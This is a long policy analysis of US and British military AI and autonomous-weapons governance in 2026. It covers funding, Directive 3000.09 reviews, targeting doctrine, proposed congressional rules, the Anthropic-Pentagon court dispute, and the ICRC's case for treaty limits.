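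President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It replaced a Biden-era document, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. That description fits the memorandum's emphasis, though two of its four "pillars" concern restraint. Under "assurance", agencies must test AI and adopt only systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Under "accountability", commanders remain responsible for civil liberties and privacy. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop could meet that definition, because it does not require approval before the system acts.

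The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2025 as, in effect, Replicator's successor. The administration proposed raising the group's budget from $225.9 million to more than $54 billion in fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk. That is roughly a 240-fold increase in a single year. The total request for drones and counter-drone systems was almost $74 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026).

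In July 2026 Hegseth placed the group and the counter-drone task force under a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that only the secretary and the deputy secretary outrank this official in decisions about buying such systems. West now holds the post. He also runs Project Agincourt, with Strasiser as his deputy, which is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September.

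### What Congress has funded and allowed

By late November 2026 Congress had approved almost none of the increase. Nearly all of the group's new money depended on a $350 billion reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a bill of that size is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Trump urged the Senate to pass it at once, but it had no realistic chance of passing, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

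Senate appropriators offered an alternative in their draft of the regular defence bill, which would give the group an additional $3 billion and the counter-drone task force $2 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The extra $3 billion is about 13 times the group's previous budget but about an eighteenth of the request. While the bill remained a draft, the government was running on stopgap funding that expired on 11 December, and stopgaps normally hold programmes near the previous year's level.

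The senators objected more to the method of funding than to drones. They want "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases". A company that expects one enormous order and then nothing has little reason to build a factory. The senators also point out that stopgap laws do not extend programmes that rely on reconciliation money, and that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the funds. This weakens the claim that the United States lacks only the money to build a mass drone force.

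Without the reconciliation bill, the Pentagon could still pay for drones by cutting other weapons. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, raised this possibility in June, saying that the trade-off would be against "exquisite weapons and systems" and that the question was "how much of those are we willing to sacrifice" (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). That would be a much more serious bet on mass than buying drones with extra money, because the force would lose some of its high-end weapons.

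The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Its start-up money depends on the doubtful reconciliation bill, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". In the American system, the services (the Army, Navy and so on) recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commands direct operations with those forces. A command with some powers of both kinds could buy its own drones, train the people who use them and help decide how to fight with them. Special Operations Command already works partly this way.

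A provision in the Senate's draft defence policy bill would authorise a comparable Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. According to the National Law Review, the command would have its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational tests, but less purchasing power than Hegseth has in mind. The House had no matching provision, and the two chambers were still negotiating in late November. The authority over tests deserves more scrutiny than it has had, because operational testing is supposed to show whether a weapon works in realistic conditions, and a commander whose job is to spread autonomous weapons has an interest in the weapon passing.

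For now, the portfolio manager's office can recommend how to shift money between programmes, advise the services on people and units, and try out a new way of buying, but the services keep most of the funds and contracts. West and Strasiser want each regional commander to choose a mix of systems, because the Pacific and Europe need different ones. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that the Pentagon would decide which systems to expand and which to cut based on competitions, exercises and combat. The letter gives no start date for the testing.

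### Delay as an operational risk

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026, with its signed refusals and 30-day deadline, treated late testing or approval as a risk to the mission and to the soldiers who have to fight without the equipment. He had already applied this idea more widely. Previously, such lateness was treated as a management problem that delayed a programme and raised its cost.

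The change started with purchasing. The War Secretary's reforms of November 2025 openly accept more risk in return for faster fielding, according to Holland & Knight's *War Secretary Announces Strategy Regarding Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025). Managers must keep scorecards of the time between confirming a need and fielding a weapon. An earlier draft of the memo would have required every board and review to "justify its existence" by showing how it speeds delivery, according to Edwards's *Pentagon Draft Memo Signals Overhaul of Acquisition Process* (2025). A safety review would usually struggle to meet that test, because it is useful mainly when it leads to a delay.

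In the January AI strategy, Hegseth applied the same reasoning to software. He called for eliminating "blockers" in testing and certification, data sharing, contracting and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Anyone who refuses a data request from the Pentagon's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days, just as the counter-drone memo requires officials who say no to explain why. The strategy names no exceptions to the board's waiver power, which therefore appears to cover the reviews of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, since the directive is a policy rather than a statute.

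In the strategy's best-known sentence, Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for making a system pursue what its users intend, and most readers will take it that way. It can also mean getting every office in a large bureaucracy to agree, in which case the sentence expresses ordinary impatience with that process. In the AI sense, the sentence is a general judgment, made before anyone has looked at a particular system, that unintended behaviour matters less than delay. That may be true of a program that drafts supply orders, but it is much less likely to be true of one that picks targets.

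Treating every blocker alike also hides the difference between delays that make a weapon worse and delays that expose its faults. Suppose an intelligence agency holds thousands of images of an enemy's inflatable decoy tanks and takes a year to release them. Target-recognition software trained without them will attack decoys, and perhaps other things that look like tanks. Sharing the images sooner would make the weapon more accurate as well as available earlier. Skipping the test that would have revealed its trouble with decoys would also make it available earlier, but would leave the fault in place. Advocates of speed have a strong case against the first kind of delay, which seems to be common. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) devoted a paper to the barriers that slow American military AI, and expects physical autonomous systems to spread less easily than software for analysis and decision support.

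### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The revised joint targeting doctrine, which the public knows only through Bloomberg's account, applies the same thinking to the use of force. A new chapter on the future of targeting forecasts that AI will initiate actions under human monitoring. It also forecasts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and check whether data from different sensors agree.

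They also had doubts about relying on AI alone, which the text describes as a source of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that automation is "not a replacement for human thinking". The revision, which also has new material on reducing civilian harm, came soon after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab. Bloomberg could not establish whether the revision drew on lessons from that war.

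A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes the future. The statement about targets also covers only AI, which may exclude the automatic defensive guns on ships that can select and fire at missiles, because they run on ordinary software. The official did not explain which decisions are critical.

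The phrase "initiates actions" is just as vague. It covers an AI system that turns a satellite camera towards a suspicious convoy and one that launches a missile at the convoy. Most people who accept the first would want to know a lot more before accepting the second. Until the Pentagon publishes the text or the promised guidelines, the doctrine is good evidence of where its planners expect to go, but weak evidence of what any commander may do now.

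### The comparison with mission command

Some advocates argue that delegating to machines is nothing new, because armies already practise mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. The Prussian army developed the practice in the nineteenth century, when a general's orders often reached the front too late to be useful. A drone that has lost its link to its operator cannot receive timely orders either, so some propose giving drones a form of commander's intent.

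The comparison between automated weapons and soldiers under command has some force. A captain who sends a lieutenant over a hill with 30 soldiers does not approve each shot. The captain sets limits beforehand, expects some mistakes and accepts them because a platoon that kept asking for permission would lose. If control required a senior person to approve every shot, most modern infantry warfare would lack it.

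But mission command depends on the lieutenant being a person. The US Army's 2019 doctrine lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A drone may be competent at a narrow task, and a commander can give it a mission order and accept the risk, but shared understanding is much harder to achieve. Suppose the captain orders the lieutenant to destroy trucks on a certain road to keep supplies from reaching an enemy garrison. An hour later the garrison surrenders, and the trucks come back along the road carrying wounded men. The lieutenant will see that the order no longer serves its purpose and hold fire, while a drone that has only a picture of a truck and a map of the road will attack.

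Better software may narrow this gap. A system that can process the order in words, together with reports of the surrender, might cancel the attack. The captain would still need reason to believe it would do so in an untested situation. Captains learn how far to trust a lieutenant through months of exercises together, but an update can remove the grounds for trusting software, and Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of release. A thousand drones with the same software may also all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas thirty lieutenants will misread an order in different ways, and most will not misread it at all.

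Responsibility is the other weak point. A lieutenant can question an order, must refuse one that is clearly unlawful and can face a court martial for what happens. A drone can do none of this, so a commander who delegates to one still takes all of the blame despite giving up part of the judgment. Under the targeting doctrine, commanders remain responsible whatever automated tools they use.

Delegating to present weapons is closer to giving the detailed orders that mission command replaced, except that nobody is there to notice when an order no longer makes sense. This is a reason to limit such orders to one kind of target, a small area and a short time, but not to stop giving them altogether.

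### Counting errors as well as delays

Critics object that the new accounting records the harm from delay but not the harm from error. A simplified case shows why both matter. Suppose a unit loses two soldiers a month to enemy drones while it waits for a defensive gun, and a fault in the gun, if there is one, would kill ten people before anyone corrected it. Another month of testing is worthwhile if it has more than a 20% chance of finding such a fault. At 30%, the extra month would prevent three deaths on average, compared with the two soldiers lost during the delay. At 10%, it would prevent only one death on average.

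An official who counts only the delay will field the gun in both cases, and one who counts only the errors will keep testing in both. Weighing both is hard because the two soldiers appear in a casualty report every month, while the chance of finding a fault is a guess until somebody runs the test. The calculation also combines deaths from different groups. If the ten who die are airline passengers and the two are soldiers, fielding the gun early transfers risk from the military to civilians, which a single total does not show.

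Advocates of speed can reasonably reply that officials rarely faced blame for a weapon that never arrived, so earlier decisions gave too little weight to the harm caused by delay, and counting that harm corrects the imbalance. The new policy also addresses errors. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to propose standard methods for testing national-security AI. West and Strasiser promise that systems "will not be declared ready on paper", and write that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". Early use in small numbers can also reveal faults that a test range would miss, before the force has bought 100,000 copies.

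The reply works against anyone who wants to go back to ignoring delay, but it is less convincing as a defence of what is measured now. The January strategy calls for monthly figures on how fast the seven projects deploy their systems, and says that usage and "mission impact" will largely determine which AI efforts keep their funding. Mission impact could include wrong strikes, but Hegseth did not require anyone to report them. Managers will attend to the numbers that determine their budgets. A count of unintended engagements and near misses would be easy to add to the same scorecard, and would help test the claim that speed is worth the risk.

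Some errors are also hard to count in combat. When a gun fails to fire at an incoming drone and the drone hits the unit's own camp, the unit will report it that day. But a drone strike on the wrong truck 30 kilometres away may be recorded as a success, and it will count in the system's favour unless someone inspects the site or an investigator finds the mistake months later.

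## The case for human judgment as a design requirement

Many officers, officials and defence scholars think autonomous weapons can be useful and lawful, provided that the armed forces settle, before buying them, which decisions people will make. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine a future in which AI determines what to hit. But he told a conference in Tampa that people must first be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

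Armies have a practical reason to make human judgment a requirement before they buy. Suppose an army wants an operator to be able to stop a drone that is about to hit a farmer's truck. If the first contract requires this, every competing firm will design for it. Once the army has bought 10,000 drones without it, it will probably have to settle for instructing operators to be careful.

The requirement must also be testable. The standard in Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is too vague to test by itself. A testable rule could be that, in 95 out of 100 trials, a trained operator must be able to abort within three seconds of seeing a civilian vehicle (the figures are only an illustration). The directive makes senior officials responsible for turning its principles into "concrete, testable requirements", though it contains none itself.

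### How a weapon gets through Directive 3000.09

The US Army might want a drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for rocket launchers and attacks any it finds, without an operator choosing each target.

The army must first decide whether the drone needs senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defensive ones are exempt, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer that chooses which enemy radios to block. The rocket-launcher drone fits none of these categories. If the army thought the drone was exempt, it would have to document why before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of policy, legal, testing and military staff can advise on doubtful cases.

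The army then sends its request to the under secretary of defense for policy. Three people must approve formal development: that under secretary, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Formal development starts fairly late; in smaller programmes, it begins only after engineers have reduced the main technical risks and passed a preliminary design review. This leaves room for experiments before approval, but by the time the senior officials see the design, the army and the manufacturer have already spent money and staked their reputations on it.

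Three officials must approve the drone again before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research. The Department of Defense lists what they must verify at each stage.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of judgment in the planned use | The services have demonstrated this with the equipment, doctrine and training |
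| Time and area | The weapon finishes within set limits, breaks off or asks for input | Not listed separately |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for its use account for it | Not listed separately |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and resists tampering | Protections work, and staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
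| Operators | Not listed separately | Training is adequate, and the controls are easy to understand and switch off |
| AI | Plans follow the department's ethical principles | Its use will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Two of the gaps in the right-hand column are surprising. Other parts of the directive require tests of whether a weapon stays within its time and area limits, and the lawyers must consider civilians. But the officials who approve fielding do not have to confirm separately that the finished drone is as safe for bystanders as it was designed to be. An updated directive could easily add this requirement.

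The army cannot avoid the second review by calling the drone a prototype, because "fielding" includes any prototype in operational use. If reviewers approved the drone for open desert and a commander wants to send it over a town, the army will probably need a new approval.

The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The waiver covers the senior approvals and the list that goes with them, but not the separate requirements for testing and legal review. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver, so a weapon that troops need urgently in one war could stay in service without senior review after the war ends.

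### The overdue revision

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the text of a new edition by late November, so the 2023 edition is the latest public version. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the exemptions, the signatories or the standard of judgment have changed.

The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. Congress may know more, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive. Secrecy would be harmful because companies can't design for a standard they haven't seen, and allies can't judge whether weapons built to it meet their own rules.

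### What counts as the weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS think people still read the directive too narrowly, as a rule about drones and munitions, when software increasingly makes the choice and the drone only carries it out. They would count "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands it.

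Suppose a program compares drone video with satellite images, picks out a truck and sends its coordinates to a drone, which flies there and explodes. Together, the program and the drone have selected and destroyed a truck that no person chose. Officials who looked at them separately might review neither as an autonomous weapon, because the program has no explosives and the drone does not select targets.

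The 2023 directive probably covers this case already. It defines an operator as a person, so a drone that takes its targets from software is not semi-autonomous and does not qualify for that exemption. The Pentagon's dictionary also defines a weapon system to include the related equipment the weapon needs. If so, the CSIS definition would mainly clarify the existing rule, which is still worthwhile because a busy programme office may not read the directive closely.

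But Bondar and Mande go further and want the directive to cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include a program that recommends targets for an officer to approve, and perhaps software that schedules refuelling aircraft for a bombing raid. Each US service is building its own command software, often on top of the Maven Smart System, targeting software that the Pentagon made a permanent programme in March 2026. If three of the department's most senior officials had to approve all of it, they would either delay it or sign approvals without reading them.

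Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, prefers narrower changes. He wants the Pentagon to specify how tightly bound a "specific target group" must be, which would settle his case of the scattered tanks. He also wants it to clarify where AI agents belong when they plan and carry out several steps of an operation. But he agrees that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of systems than in any one weapon, so his disagreement with CSIS is partly about how much to rewrite.

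A sensible compromise would be to require the full review whenever software sends a target to a weapon without a person choosing it, and a lighter review for software that only makes recommendations. In the lighter review, reviewers could check how often the recommendations are wrong, what evidence the officer sees and how long the officer has to look at it. This would cover the tools that most affect who gets hit, without requiring three signatures for low-risk software such as fuel scheduling.

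In their CSIS proposal, Bondar and Mande want American forces to start experimenting with autonomy in training now, writing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They would widen the rule because they expect the software to do much more.

### The provisions before Congress

A directive is easier to change than a law, so the Senate Armed Services Committee put parts of this directive into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee finished the draft on 10 June. Most of the language came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it.

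The draft would keep the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but define it in more detail. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene or stop them. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, enough monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its supporters are trying to regulate autonomous weapons rather than prevent them.

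The requirement for supervision could be a problem for drones that search for targets in heavy jamming. If someone must be able to supervise the drone throughout its flight, the requirement would rule out any weapon that works without a link to an operator. If the design must only permit supervision while a link exists, these drones could be allowed. The negotiators should say which they mean, because the two readings would produce very different forces.

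The draft would also write the directive's review process into law. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board then could not waive the senior review, though the deputy secretary might still be able to, depending on the final wording.

The committee wants a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That would provide some of the error counts that Hegseth did not ask for in his AI strategy. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, and the office is unlikely to test better with more duties and less money.

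The draft forbids using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a few days earlier. A president could therefore make the final decision without AI but rely on a list of targets ranked by software.

None of this was law by late November 2026. The House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it alongside the defence spending bill, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported. If they do not finish before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and Congress must start again. The provisions might still survive, since Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout*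 (2026).

### What kind of force this builds

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 describes a force close to the one this view favours. Its planned mix for the army is 20% crewed systems, 40% reusable uncrewed systems and 40% expendable ones, which include shells and missiles as well as one-way drones. The percentages make more sense as shares of firepower than as shares of equipment, since an artillery battery can fire more shells in a day than the British Army has tanks.

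Human control costs least per mission in the reusable part of this force. Suppose a good camera and a jam-resistant radio add $5,000 to the price of a drone. If the drone flies 50 missions, they cost $100 a mission. On a one-way drone, they cost the full $5,000 for a single mission, about seven times the price of the $700 Ukrainian night drone with lock-on. Planners will therefore be tempted to leave this equipment off expendable drones and control those drones through limits on target, area and time instead.

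The crewed part also helps with control. A crew a few kilometres behind a group of ground robots can communicate with them over a shorter link than a headquarters could, and a shorter link is usually harder to jam. The crew can also see some of the ground for themselves. But this puts people back within range of the enemy, which advocates of mass want to avoid.

The US Air Force is trying something similar with fighters. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly with a crewed fighter and carry sensors or missiles for it. In 2023 the air force based its plans on 1,000 of them, two for each of 500 fighters, and expected each to cost roughly a quarter to a third as much as an F-35. At that price a commander can accept some losses but will not use them as freely as small drones. The fighter's pilot tells them where to go and what to do, while software flies them.

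A nearby pilot will not necessarily examine every shot. Frank Kendall, then the air force secretary, said after a 2024 flight in an F-16 under AI control that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. Oversight can mean approving each shot, or watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. A pilot who is flying one aircraft, directing two more and evading enemy missiles may have time only for the second. The air force needs to decide which it means before it finalises the design of the cockpit display, because a pilot needs a clearer picture to approve a shot than to monitor an aircraft's progress.

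### British policy on target selection

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain may let AI select targets. Published British policy has not forbidden this. The Ministry of Defence's main statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), opposes weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement suited to the context, but does not require a person to choose every target. Like the American standard, it allows the required human involvement to vary with the weapon and the situation.

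British governments have also said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. This promise is harder to check because people can disagree about which weapons it covers. Suppose a drone picks out enemy tanks within an area and a one-hour period set by an officer. A campaigner could call it "fully autonomous", while a minister could say it is under adequate human control. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined.

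Letting AI select targets would fit the 2022 policy if people still set the limits, supervised where they could and answered for the result, but would break it if their role became a formality. "Select" may also mean only that software proposes targets to an officer, which would need no change of policy. Britain could remove much of the confusion by publishing a definition of the term and saying which of these uses it intends to permit.

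### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the argument over who sets the limits reached the courts. The Pentagon had been using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, since March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, citing the company's court filing.

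The talks failed, and in March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label stops military contractors from using the company's products in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic refused to allow its AI in autonomous weapons because it considered AI not yet reliable enough to be safe in them. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. The Pentagon's main objection to these limits concerned command. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that no private company should "insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon also feared that a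 model with built-in restrictions might stop working during an operation.

Both reasons have some merit. A company that has trained and tested a model may know more about how it fails than an officer who has used it for a month. But the officer is responsible for the operation, and can't plan properly around software that may refuse a task for reasons nobody explained beforehand.

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of the two designations and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban on Anthropic's products. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

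The majority in Washington relied partly on how Anthropic enforces its limits. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company could build contractual restrictions into the model through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". According to the opinion, restrictions in Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in an operation abroad. The majority rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

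Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not mean it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The September ruling still stood in late November.

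Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are safe enough, or who should set the limit on them. A supplier is a poor choice to set it for a whole country. Its executives answer to shareholders rather than voters, other suppliers may set different limits, and its next chief executive may change the limit. Partly for this reason, Bondar and Mande want the military to own the software that directs its drones, so that a company head's decisions cannot affect it. If commanders set the limit, they would know the situation but might not know how the model fails, and they would be under pressure to get results.

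A legislature is better placed to set the minimum for human judgment, because it acts in public and its rules apply to every supplier and every secretary of defense. The Senate draft would do some of this, but it would not settle the dispute in Anthropic's favour, since it permits autonomous weapons that pass review. Congress is also slow, and legislators can't anticipate every model. The department would still have to write detailed requirements, and commanders could set tighter limits for a particular operation.

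This would leave suppliers with a smaller but useful role. They could decline to sell a product for a purpose they think unsafe, and they should have to disclose every built-in restriction before signing a contract. Testers could then find out what the model refuses to do, which is much less dangerous than a unit discovering it under fire. The Pentagon could buy from someone else if the restrictions were unacceptable. A supplier would still have real power if it were the only firm with a model good enough for the job.

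### Slow reviews and wide exceptions

Critics of the directive fairly complain that senior review takes too long. The directive gives reviewers no deadline, so a request could wait for months without anyone breaking a rule. This is a reason to set a deadline while keeping the review. Two reviews of 30 days each would add about two months to a programme, which is tolerable for a weapon that takes years to develop.

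Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 includes other ways to save time. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and a service may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. When tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval while the longer-term paperwork continues. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Interim approval would be riskier for an autonomous attack drone than for a defensive gun, but it could be reasonable for a small number of drones in an empty area.

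Updates are a harder case. If a drone needs new software every six to twelve weeks, a 30-day review would take up roughly 35% to 70% of each cycle. The directive requires a new senior review only when a change takes the weapon outside the earlier approval, so reviewers can write the first approval to cover expected changes. For example, they might approve any new radio frequency or navigation method in advance but require another review for a new kind of target. Engineers would still have to test each update, and the directive requires automated tests whenever feasible.

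The objection that exceptions weaken the rule is more serious. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. An army could buy 10,000 drones that can attack by themselves, as the Altius reportedly can, but plan to use them only with an operator's approval. It would need no senior review, and could ask for permission to use their full autonomy after a war begins. The reviewers would then find it very hard to refuse, because a large stock of weapons would already be built and commanders would need them at once.

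Even the defensive exemption is wider than it sounds, because it covers "networked defense", in which the weapon may be far from the base it protects. The exemption allows only equipment as targets, not people, but an aircraft with a crew counts as equipment. A supervised interceptor that mistakes a friendly plane for a missile could therefore kill people without having gone through senior review. Abolishing the exemption would still probably lead to more deaths than it prevented, because defenders under attack need to fire quickly and exempt weapons must still go through other tests and legal reviews.

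Closing the gap for semi-autonomous weapons would have much smaller drawbacks. The Pentagon could require senior review before it buys any weapon that a software change alone could make autonomous, even if the planned use keeps a person in charge. It could also put an expiry date on every waiver. Some manufacturers would then have to remove or lock functions they would rather keep as selling points, and some cheap drones would arrive later.

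## The case for binding international limits

A national directive covers only one country's forces, and a new secretary of defense can rewrite it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to uphold and develop the law of war, wants a treaty as well. So do more than 95 governments, according to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, reported by A News in November 2026.

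The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The second group could include weapons whose software keeps learning after launch. All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their types of target, duration and area of operation, and scale of use. Armed forces could use them only where there are no civilians, and people would have to supervise them and be able to intervene.

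The ICRC counts mines, some loitering munitions and ships' close-in guns as autonomous weapons. It excludes drones that lock on to a target a person has chosen, and software that only advises an officer. The treaty it proposes would therefore not cover most of the drones now used in Ukraine. It would also fit much current practice, since armed forces typically aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and under supervision. The ICRC fears that armed forces are relaxing these practices. It points out that states banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely, and wants states to act as early on autonomous weapons.

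### The legal, moral and accountability arguments

The law of war places three main duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Distinction requires them to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as rechecking the target or waiting until a street is empty.

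All three depend on circumstances, and the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC concludes that the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and time in which it is active. If a drone may attack any truck in a ten-kilometre square for six hours, the commander has to be confident about every truck that could drive in during that time.

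The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. Their argument has some merit, because the law already sets out what a gunner must consider when shelling a crossroads without seeing who will be there when the shells land. But the gunner only has to predict what will happen at one place over about a minute. Governments agree on the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and a treaty could settle their disagreement over what those duties require when a weapon searches for targets for six hours.

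On 4 September, a group of government experts was about to adopt a text on these weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate accepted paragraphs that use the word "must" only as far as each state's existing obligations go. She added that Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that spells out many of the rules on attacks. If the same sentence can bind two neighbouring states differently, the present law seems to need clarifying.

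The legal argument is most convincing for weapons that target people. A tank's status as a target is unlikely to change within an hour, but a soldier can be wounded or surrender within seconds, after which it is unlawful to attack him. Engineers might train software to recognise raised hands, but if it reliably spared everyone who raised them, attackers could advance with their hands up. A human defender would see through this trick. Russia claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. A machine has no fear and could in principle wait longer than a frightened soldier before firing, but the Russian delegate offered no evidence that existing autonomous weapons reduce civilian harm.

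Campaigners also argue that it is immoral for a machine to decide who dies, even when its decision is lawful. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the November conference that allowing this would cross a "moral red line", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Software only matches a shape to a profile, so it cannot see an enemy as a person and hold back, as a soldier can.

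The obvious objection to requiring a human decision to kill is that it makes no difference to the person killed. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, the requirement would lead to more deaths, and its defenders would have to say how many they would accept. Nobody has shown that weapons which hunt people perform that well, so defenders do not have to answer yet. Weapons that target tanks pose a more immediate difficulty. A drone that searches for tanks kills their crews without anyone having chosen them, and the ICRC would allow it. The ICRC's distinction between targeting people and targeting objects therefore rests more on practical differences, such as how easily software recognises a tank and how rarely civilians drive one, than on the moral principle.

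The third argument concerns blame. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. For example, a commander might send an autonomous drone to find rocket launchers, and it might hit a school bus. The programmer may have finished work on it two years earlier, and the testers may have found no fault. Criminal courts usually look for someone who intended the harm or knowingly took an unlawful risk, and in this case there may be no such person.

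Like an autonomous weapon, a shell with a faulty fuse can kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime, and in both cases the state still has to answer for what its forces did. Clear limits would narrow this gap in criminal accountability. If a treaty allowed a weapon to search for targets for one hour and the commander authorised six, a prosecutor would have a specific breach to prove. The accountability argument therefore supports limits on autonomous weapons better than it supports a complete ban.

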